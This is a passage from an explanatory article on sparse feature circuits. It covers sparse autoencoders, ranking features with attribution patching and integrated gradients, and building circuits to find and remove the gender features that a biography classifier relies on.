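# Finding and Editing the Features That Drive a Language Model's Behaviour, Including Reliance on Gender and Race

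## What the method does and the parts it is built from

A language model is a neural network that converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers layer by layer, and predicts the next word from the result. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers stand for. One of its methods, the sparse feature circuit, splits them into parts that a person can often name and finds the few parts that drive a particular behaviour. The person can then switch off any of those parts that the model should not be using.

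*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a classifier that labels short biographies as "professor" or "nurse". All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label exactly as well as profession did. The data could not show which of the two the classifier had learned.

### The biographies

The texts come from a dataset that predates the method by several years. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it for *Bias in Bios* by searching a public archive of web pages for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations. The job title became the label, and they removed the sentence that contained it, so a classifier has to infer the occupation from the rest. Their example is an invented nurse called Nancy Lee. Without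 its first sentence, her biography still mentions a degree from Lehigh University and a career in patient support and diabetes, and it still contains the words "She" and "Nancy". The gender labels are based on pronouns and are binary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels leave some people out.

De-Arteaga and colleagues were interested in hiring. A simple classifier based only on which words occur recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would start from a pool even more male than the profession. Removing first names and eleven words such as "she" and "mr" narrowed the gaps but did not close them. A second classifier could still predict gender from the scrubbed text 68.2% of the time, compared with 50%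 by chance, partly from words like "husband" and "mother". Too many ordinary words correlate with gender to delete them all, which is one reason to look for the signal inside the model instead.

Marks and colleagues drew two smaller datasets from this one. The *ambiguous set* holds only male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set* holds equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, so gender carries no information about profession. The label "nurse" for a male nurse is a *disambiguating label*, because a classifier that tracks profession gets him right, while one that tracks gender classifies him as a professor. Half of the balanced set has disambiguating labels, and none of the ambiguous set does.

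Nearly all earlier techniques for removing an unwanted signal need some disambiguating labels. Marks and colleagues trained on the ambiguous set alone and kept the balanced set for scoring, with one exception described below. On the balanced set, their smaller classifier's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9%, so it had mostly learned gender. Perfect overlap between the two signals is a worst case, but near-perfect overlap can occur when each class of training data comes from a different source. Marks and colleagues also argue that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody intended it, even though it may predict the labels well.

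### Activations and neurons

A model first breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer contains two sublayers that read from the stream and add something back. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. The other sublayer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Writing $r$ for the stream, $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output at layer $i$:

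$$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

The model's *activations* are the values at these points for a given input. Marks and colleagues worked with two openly available models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Pythia-70M is tiny by today's standards, with six layers and 512 numbers per token in its stream. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers.

To turn either model into a classifier, they averaged its residual-stream activations over all the tokens of a biography and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. A simple classifier like this, trained on a model's internal activations, is called a *probe*. For Pythia they used activations from the second-to-last layer, which gave the best accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. For Gemma many layers did equally well, and here they did consult the balanced set, picking the layer whose probe generalised worst to leave the most room for improvement.

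Researchers more often use probes to measure what information a network's hidden layers contain. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare them to thermometers and add the standard warning that finding information in an activation does not explain how the model uses it. A gender probe would have a further drawback here, because someone must suspect that gender matters, and have gender labels, before training it.

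Individual *neurons*, meaning single coordinates of an activation vector, are poor units for analysis, even though they are the natural place to look for smaller parts. A neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Switching off a polysemantic neuron to remove one meaning also removes the others.

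The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because otherwise the combinations interfere.

Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons mix meanings. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each with a different correct next token. The lowest achievable prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82, if the neuron fires for one kind of input, and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if it fires for two. Mixing meanings lowers the loss in this case even without superposition, so training a model to have sparse activations would not by itself produce readable neurons.

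### Splitting an activation into features

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, one can try to recover the combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that does this by learning to rewrite activations. It has a large dictionary of directions, and it expresses each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a *feature*, a fixed direction of length one. The number $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation on this input. It is never negative, and for most features it is zero. The bias $b$ is the same for every input. The *SAE error*, $\epsilon(x)$, is whatever the sum does not capture. To compute the feature activations, the SAE subtracts the bias from $x$, multiplies by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset for each feature and replaces negative results with zero.

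Training adjusts the dictionary, the matrix and the offsets to make a two-part loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, which is the decomposition without the error. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises the total amount of feature activation, which encourages the SAE to reconstruct each input from few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

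A toy case with two neurons and three features shows the arithmetic. Let $v_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for female pronouns, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ for nursing vocabulary and $v_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$ for academic vocabulary, with $b = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first neuron is polysemantic, since both female pronouns and academic vocabulary raise it. Suppose a token in a nurse's biography produces $x = (2.6, 1.9)$. Subtracting the bias leaves $(2.1, 1.4)$, and there are endlessly many ways to build that from three directions:

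| Feature activations ($f_1, f_2, f_3$) | SAE error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 1.8, 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.410 |
| 2.1, 1.4, 0 | (0, 0) | 0.350 |
| 2.05, 1.35, 0 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.345 |

Both exact reconstructions are arithmetically correct, but the one without academic vocabulary has a smaller penalty and also makes more sense for a nurse's biography. Shrinking the two active features slightly gives the lowest total loss, despite introducing a small error. The penalty therefore causes some of the SAE error, which would remain even with a perfect dictionary.

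Setting the pronoun feature to zero and keeping everything else the same, including the error, changes the activation to $(0.55, 1.9)$ and leaves the nursing signal intact. Setting the first neuron to zero would also have removed the pronoun signal here, but on a professor's biography it would have removed part of the academic signal too.

The real dictionaries are much larger. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each attention output, each MLP output, each layer's residual stream and the initial token vectors, each with 32,768 features. They trained each SAE on about two billion tokens of general text. In the residual stream, an average token activates between 54 and 108 features, depending on the layer, and the reconstructions account for 85% to 96% of the variance in the activations. For Gemma, they used SAEs that other researchers had published.

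The SAE's loss has no term for gender, professions or the classifier. This makes the SAE useful for finding signals nobody suspected, but its features are not guaranteed to correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Some clearly do. One Pythia feature is active on female-related words in women's biographies and makes the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". Another is active on "RN" and "nurse".

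Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers with an interest in AI safety to rate how interpretable features and neurons were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. Among the units with the most effect on the biography classifier, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have disagreed more. With an average of 52.8 for random features, there are also many that nobody can confidently label.

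### Circuits and ablation

Features show what information is present, but explaining a behaviour also requires knowing which features matter for it and how they affect one another. A model's computation can be represented as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output affects another. A *circuit* is a small part of that graph that is responsible for a chosen behaviour. In a *sparse feature circuit*, the nodes are SAE features and SAE errors. Including the errors means that the graph still accounts for everything the model computes. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the interpretable part of the graph then depends on errors that people cannot interpret.

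The basic test of whether a component matters is *ablation*, which fixes the component at a value that carries no information about the input and lets the rest of the model run. The simplest value is zero. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero unreliable for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. A head's output may have a large average that later layers depend on, and zeroing the head removes that average along with the information about the input. They instead replaced the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Zero works better for SAE features, because a feature that is absent from a text already has an activation of zero. Marks and colleagues set features to their averages when testing grammar circuits and to zero when editing the biography classifier.

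Ablation can also mislead, because removing a component does not always remove the behaviour it normally produces. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which took over a task only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally perform it.

### A short history

Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of circuits in 2020, studying mostly individual neurons in an image classifier. They traced, for example, how detectors for wheels and windows combine into a detector for cars. Two years later, Wang and colleagues applied the approach to a language model. They explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit covers most of the task, but finding it took a lot of manual work. A whole attention head is also too coarse to label "gender"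 or "nursing".

*Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, traces them to work from 2011 that trained on images and recovered features such as edges. Two groups extended SAEs to language models in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that features in Pythia's residual stream scored higher than neurons on an automated test of interpretability, although the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published similar results on a one-layer model. Cunningham and colleagues had also traced one feature, which predicts a closing parenthesis, back to the earlier features that activate it. Marks and colleagues say on their project page that this small example inspired their own method. They released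 the preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits* in March 2024 and presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Anthropic later used a related method in *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces a model's MLPs with more interpretable substitutes and graphs the steps behind a single answer. Anthropic released the software publicly in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*.

Whether SAEs are necessary is again an open question. In the newest work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons reproduce the behaviour on Marks and colleagues' grammar tasks almost perfectly, a circuit as small as one made of SAE features. They used a better method for ranking components, and they read the neurons inside the MLP, before its final matrix mixes them. Earlier comparisons read the MLP's output, after the mixing. The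 low interpretability ratings above were also for that output, so they do not settle how readable the neurons inside the MLP are. A small circuit may still be hard to read, and the biography edit needs readable parts because a person has to decide what each one does.

### The steps in order

Marks and colleagues call the editing procedure SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. The steps below also include finding the circuit and the final test.

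1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. For the biographies, the number is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Rank the features by their indirect effect, which is how far that number moves when one feature takes a different value and the rest of the model runs on.
3. Keep the features and SAE errors with the largest effects, link them into a circuit, and check how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces.
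4. Judge each feature in the circuit. A person looks at the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, then decides whether it belongs to the task. The feature for "RN" and "nurse" stays, and the one that promotes "née" goes.
5. Remove the rejected features by setting them to zero on every input. Retraining the probe on the ambiguous set afterwards is optional, and can recover accuracy that the removal cost.
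6. Test the edited classifier on the balanced set, where a male nurse and a female professor can show whether it still relies on gender.

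## Ranking features by their effect on a decision

To start a circuit search, the user chooses which texts to run through the model and which number to measure at the end. These choices define the behaviour under study, so a feature with a large effect under one pair of choices may have none under another.

### Choosing the texts and the output measure

The texts can come in pairs that differ in one respect. To study how a model matches verbs to their subjects, Marks and colleagues paired inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The two texts match at every other position, so any difference in the model's output must come from the change from singular to plural. Pairs are suitable when the user already knows which distinction to study and can write it as a small change to a text.

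The same control limits what pairs can show. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the name task from the previous section and pairs a sentence in which John gives the bag with one in which Mary does. The comparison picks out components that track who gave the bag, but it misses those that detect that a name should come next, because they do the same thing in both sentences.

For the biographies, Marks and colleagues used single labelled texts and set features to zero instead of replacing them with values from a paired text. A biography and a copy with every "she" changed to "he" would make a good pair, but only someone who already suspected that gender mattered would think to write the copy. With single texts, any feature that the classifier's output depends on can show up, but the resulting list is less specific because it includes features that a well-chosen pair would have cancelled out.

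The output measure depends on what the model is choosing between. For two competing answers, a natural measure is the difference between their log probabilities, such as $\log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$ after "The teacher". This equals the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, called *logits*. Raising both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so components that only make a verb more likely have no effect on it.

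For a single labelled text, such as one of the biographies, the usual measure is the loss, $-\log P(\text{correct label})$. This also works for next-word prediction, where the label is the actual next word.

Other measures can distort the ranking. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most effects add up roughly linearly in the logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. Accuracy is worse, since it does not change until an answer flips. Log probability flattens out when the model is confident, and it cannot show that a change raised both the right and the wrong answer.

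Only the flattening affects the biography classifier, because it has only two labels, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. When the classifier's confidence in the right label goes from 99% to 99.9%, the logit rises by 2.3 but the loss falls by only 0.009. A small change to a feature may therefore look unimportant on the biographies where the classifier is most confident.

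### The indirect effect

Let $m$ be the output measure and $a$ the activation of one component, which may be a single number or a vector. Call the text under study $x_{\text{clean}}$ and its partner $x_{\text{patch}}$. The *indirect effect* of the component is

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})$ means running the model on the clean text, overwriting $a$ with the value it takes on the partner text, and recomputing everything downstream. The term "indirect effect" comes from the statistics of causation, where it means the part of a cause's influence that passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the change of text and the intermediate step is the component. Researchers call the exact measurement of this effect *activation patching*.

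For single texts, zero takes the place of the partner's value:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a nurse's biography a 90% probability of "nurse", and this falls to 60% when the user sets the feature for female pronouns to zero. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the indirect effect is about 0.41. A positive effect means that the feature was helping the classifier get this biography right. On the ambiguous set, a gender feature and a nursing feature both help, so both get positive effects, and the ranking doesn't determine which of them the classifier should use.

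The direction of the swap also affects what it tests. Nanda inserts values from the clean text into a run on the altered text, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the original answer. Marks and colleagues insert altered values into the clean run, which tests whether the answer gets worse without the original value. If a component has a backup, the second test can show little effect even when the component is enough to restore the answer in the first.

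### Estimating every effect at once

Measuring indirect effects exactly takes one run of the model per component. The user can skip inactive features, which make up most of the dictionary, because setting them to zero changes nothing. Even so, the averages that Marks and colleagues report for their Pythia SAEs add up to about 1,500 active features per token in the layers that the biography classifier uses. A 100-token biography would need roughly 150,000 runs, and the ranking requires an average over many biographies.

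This is impractical in larger models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

Nanda proposed a shortcut called *attribution patching*, which replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around its current state. If the component's value moves by a small amount $\delta$, the measure becomes

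$$m(a + \delta) \approx m(a) + \nabla_a m \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes as each coordinate of $a$ changes. Moving from the clean value to the partner's value means $\delta = a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}$. Subtracting $m(a)$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the indirect effect:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

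The saving comes from computing all the gradients in one backward pass. A *forward pass* runs the model from text to output. A *backward pass* then applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, which gives the gradient of $m$ with respect to every activation in the model. Two forward passes supply the clean and partner values, and each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. For single texts the partner's value is zero, so one forward pass is enough.

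Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching covers the same heads and positions with the compute of about four forward passes, making it about 30,000 times faster.

Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. Ranking a component too high does little harm, because the user can measure the exact effects of the top components and discard any that were overrated. Ranking one too low is a bigger problem, because the user may never look at it again.

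### When the gradient misses an effect

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but swapping or zeroing an activation can be a large change. Suppose a model's output measure is $m = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ up to 1 and is flat beyond. For example, $a$ could represent the amount of female-associated language in a biography, and $m$ the confidence of a classifier, which stops rising once there is enough of that language.

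Suppose $a$ starts at 2 and we set it to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is $-1$. But the curve is flat at $a = 2$, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates the effect as $0 \times (0 - 2) = 0$. It would therefore rank this component at the bottom, even though the component determines the entire output.

*Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values:

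$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In the toy case this gives ten values of $a$ from 0 to 1.8:

| $a$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
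|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and $0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -1$, the true effect. The perfect match depends on taking the gradient at the kink, $a = 1$, to be 0. Taking it to be 1 would give $-1.2$. For a component that moves alone, the estimate approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, because adding up a function's slope along a path recovers its total change. (The 2024 preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits* prints the formula without the factor $1/N$, which would turn the answer into $-10$. The published version has it.)

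Marks and colleagues compared the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects on 30 inputs from their verb-agreement data in Pythia-70M. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and SAE errors, but it underestimated effects in the MLP of layer 0 and in the residual stream of the early layers. Integrated gradients corrected most of this underestimation, and they used that method for their experiments.

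Nanda had already seen larger errors for "big" activations such as the residual stream than for "small" ones such as the output of one head. One reason is that the model normalises the stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each sublayer uses it. Swapping a whole stream vector changes the amount of rescaling, and a straight line approximates the effect of that change poorly.

Integrated gradients takes more compute because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. Only components that do not feed into one another can share these passes, so the extra compute grows with both the number of points and the depth of the model. The Pythia classifier draws on 16 places that have an SAE, so using ten points at each takes at most 160 pairs of passes per text, which is far more than one but far fewer than 150,000.

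*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that takes less compute. It moves along a line between the initial token vectors of the two texts and lets all later activations change accordingly, so one set of passes covers every component. But because all the activations change together, the average no longer converges on the effect of changing one component alone.

Kramár and colleagues found that the ranking can also miss an important component when its effects on the output through different routes nearly cancel. Suppose the direct route contributes $+10$ and a route through later layers contributes $-9$, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values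 of the results. Blocking a layer that carries one of the cancelling routes removes that route's contribution, so it no longer offsets the other's.

They also handle attention separately, because attention weights come from a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, much like the one in the toy case. They recompute these weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

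### Features and errors as nodes

An ordinary language model contains no SAE features, so there is no gradient to read off for them. Marks and colleagues insert them. At every place with an SAE, they pause the forward pass, split the activation $x$ into features, bias and SAE error, and put the sum back. The sum is numerically identical to $x$, so the model's output stays the same. But the computation now passes through each feature activation $f_i$ and through the error, so they count as nodes, with gradients and indirect effects like any other component. For a feature, the gradient is

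$$\nabla_{f_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_i$$

which measures how strongly the output responds to a push in the feature's direction. For the error, the gradient is $\nabla_x m$ itself.

The nurse's token from the previous section shows how this works. Its pronoun feature had an activation of 2.05, its nursing feature 1.35, and its SAE error was $(0.05, 0.05)$. Suppose that the gradient of the loss at this point is $(-0.3, -0.5)$, meaning that an increase in either neuron lowers the loss. Attribution patching then estimates the effect of setting each node to zero:

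| Node | Calculation | Estimated effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns, direction $(1, 0)$ | $-2.05 \times (-0.3)$ | 0.615 |
| Nursing vocabulary, direction $(0, 1)$ | $-1.35 \times (-0.5)$ | 0.675 |
| SAE error | $-(0.05 \times (-0.3) + 0.05 \times (-0.5))$ | 0.040 |

The three estimated effects add up to 1.33, which is also the estimate for removing all three nodes together. Estimates for nodes in the same place always add up like this because a straight-line approximation has no interactions, but the true effects may not. Adding estimates across layers doesn't make sense, because the sum would count an early feature's influence again in the later features it activates.

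The software that calculates gradients needs two adjustments before any of this works. The natural way to compute the error is to subtract the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the original activation. Write $x_{\text{up}}$ for the activation before the split and $x_{\text{down}}$ for the copy that the model continues with. Then

$$x_{\text{down}} = \hat{x} + (x_{\text{up}} - \hat{x}) = x_{\text{up}}$$

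Raising a feature's activation by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reconstruction along that feature's direction and subtracts 0.1 from the error. These changes cancel, so the software computes a gradient of zero for every feature. Marks and colleagues therefore apply a *stop-gradient* to the error, which makes the software treat it as a constant during the backward pass. A change in a feature then carries through to the output, as it does in the actual edit, which sets the feature to zero and leaves the error unchanged.

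On its own, the stop-gradient would distort the gradients of earlier nodes. With the error held constant, gradients can flow back from $x_{\text{down}}$ to $x_{\text{up}}$ only through the SAE, so anything in $x_{\text{up}}$ that the SAE fails to represent would seem to have no influence on the output. Marks and colleagues fix this with a *pass-through gradient*, which copies the gradient at $x_{\text{down}}$ directly to $x_{\text{up}}$ during the backward pass, as though the split had never happened. This restores the original model's exact gradient for everything upstream, so an early feature's estimated effect takes in all its later consequences, including those that run through SAE errors.

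These steps give one estimate for each node at each token of each text. To get a single score, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all the tokens of a biography and then average over biographies. For verb agreement, they score each position separately because it plays the same role in every text, so a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb count as two nodes. They keep every node whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, which leaves 67 features for the Pythia biography classifier.

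Averaging before taking the absolute value gives a score of zero to any feature that helps on half the texts and hurts equally on the other half. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value first, but this loses the distinction between helping and hurting.

### Better estimates since 2025

Several groups have tried to match the accuracy of integrated gradients with less computation, or to identify which estimates are unreliable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining the outputs of classifiers. The forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, the method treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, and replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio of its output to its input.

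In the toy case, that ratio is $1/2$ at $a = 2$, so the rule estimates the effect of moving from 2 to 0 as $0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -1$, which is correct and takes only one backward pass. The estimate is exact because the function is zero at zero and the move ends there. For a move from 2 to 0.5, the rule would give $-0.75$, but the true effect is $-0.5$.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the method's estimates with exact effects on 100 pairs from the name task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, their method's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. They also searched for verb-agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained. Their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and finding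 them took the same amount of computation as attribution patching. Users of the method have to choose rules that suit each model's architecture. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the rules of Arora and colleagues, whose small neuron circuits the previous section mentioned.

Another approach keeps the gradient and adds a term for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the approximation by one order:

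$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to the activation. One additional backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without building $H$. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in how the rest of the network responds, and very little from the curvature of the component itself. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated, and correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse.

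For large moves, they split the path into steps and apply the correction at each one. The table gives their average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
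| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |

Five corrected steps do about as well as integrated gradients for the same number of backward passes, and Zhang and Wang could still run them on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A single step can overshoot badly, as it did on Pythia-410M. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, every method was still about 40% off. A single step would also fail in the toy case, because the first and second derivatives are both zero at $a = 2$, while five steps would give $-0.8$.

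A large correction relative to the original estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be far off. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component whose correction exceeded 0.3 times the original estimate caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The same check correctly flagged an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names. The head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

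For SAE features, ordinary attribution patching may already be accurate enough. Zhang and Wang checked about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 on the name task, and the estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or better. Their correction cut the small remaining error by more than 80%. However, they did not test the earliest layers, where Marks and colleagues had found problems.

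The effect of setting activations to zero, as the biography edit does, can also be harder to estimate than the effect of swapping them. For attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 18.3% for zeroing and 7.4% for swapping in activations from the same text with one random word replaced. In GPT-2, estimates were also less accurate for zeroing than for swapping in values from other texts, but in Pythia-410M they were more accurate.

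In the newest proposal, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a limited number of exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates. They noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign, so they measure a small sample exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they did not measure. They use the rest of the exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. This lowered the average error by up to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on those components.

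Each component's error also tends to be similar from one prompt to the next. Corrections that Zhang and colleagues learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for factual recall. These corrections are more useful for ranking features than adding the same number to every estimate on a prompt, which does not change their order. Zhang and colleagues studied attention heads and neurons, so it remains unknown whether SAE features have equally regular errors.

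None of these methods is guaranteed to work on a new task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, first tried gradient-based estimates, but the resulting circuits did not reproduce the models' behaviour well enough. It then returned to exact measurement and kept the amount of computation manageable by testing only attention heads and leaving every MLP in the circuit.

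For the biography classifier, checking the exact effects of the 67 features on the final list takes only 67 forward passes per text. This check removes features whose estimates were too high, but it misses any gender feature whose estimate was too low to reach the list, and that feature stays active after the edit. Kramár and colleagues suggest a test for such omissions. The user patches random groups of low-ranked components together, measures how far the output moves, and calculates from the results how likely it is that a large effect remains hidden among those components.

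## Connecting features into a circuit and checking it

A ranked list of features does not show how they affect one another. An early-layer feature that responds to "she" may influence the biography classifier only by activating a later feature for female pronouns, so both features can be parts of one mechanism. Estimating the links between features turns the list into a circuit. A separate test then measures how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

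### The effect of a link

A link runs from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, each of which is a feature or an SAE error. Its effect is the change in the output measure $m$ when $d$ takes the value it would have if $u$ changed and every node between them stayed the same. Marks and colleagues estimate this with the same kind of straight-line approximation that they use for nodes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

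The factors, from right to left, are the change in the upstream node $u$, the change in $d$ per unit change in $u$, and the change in the output per unit change in $d$. For single texts, $u_{\text{patch}}$ is zero.

In the nurse's biography from the previous sections, the pronoun feature had an activation of 2.05, and the gradient of the loss with respect to it was $-0.3$. Suppose an earlier feature for the word "she" has an activation of 2, and each unit of that activation raises the pronoun feature's activation by 0.5. The estimated effect of the link between the two features is $-0.3 \times 0.5 \times (0 - 2) = 0.3$. The pronoun feature's estimated effect was 0.615, so about half of that effect comes from the earlier feature.

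If the downstream node is an SAE error, $d$ is a vector with 512 coordinates in Pythia, and finding $\nabla_u d$ directly would take one backward pass per coordinate. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing $\nabla_d m$ first and treating it as a constant. The product $\nabla_d m \cdot d$ is a single number, so finding its gradient with respect to $u$ takes only one more backward pass.

Links between successive layers of the residual stream need a correction. A feature in one layer's stream can affect a feature in the next layer's stream directly, because the stream carries its contents forward. It can also do so through the attention or MLP sublayer in between, and the circuit already has nodes and links for those routes. In the preprint, Marks and colleagues therefore subtract the influence that passes through each intermediate node $w$:

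$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \Big( \nabla_u d - \sum_w \nabla_w d \, \nabla_u w \Big) (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose the "she" feature and the pronoun feature are in successive layers of the stream, and part of the influence passes through an MLP feature. Each unit of the "she" feature raises the MLP feature by 0.4, and each unit of the MLP feature raises the pronoun feature by 0.5. This route accounts for $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ of the total 0.5 per unit, which leaves 0.3 per unit for the direct link. The direct link's effect therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.18. Without this correction, the graph would count the other 0.12 twice, once on the direct link and once on the route through the MLP.

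The subtraction works in Pythia because its attention and MLP sublayers run in parallel. In Gemma, the MLP takes the attention sublayer's output as input, so a third route passes through both, and the formula would subtract that route twice, once for each sublayer. The method in the published paper instead holds all intermediate nodes constant during the backward pass, which leaves only the direct route in either model.

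### Thresholds and token positions

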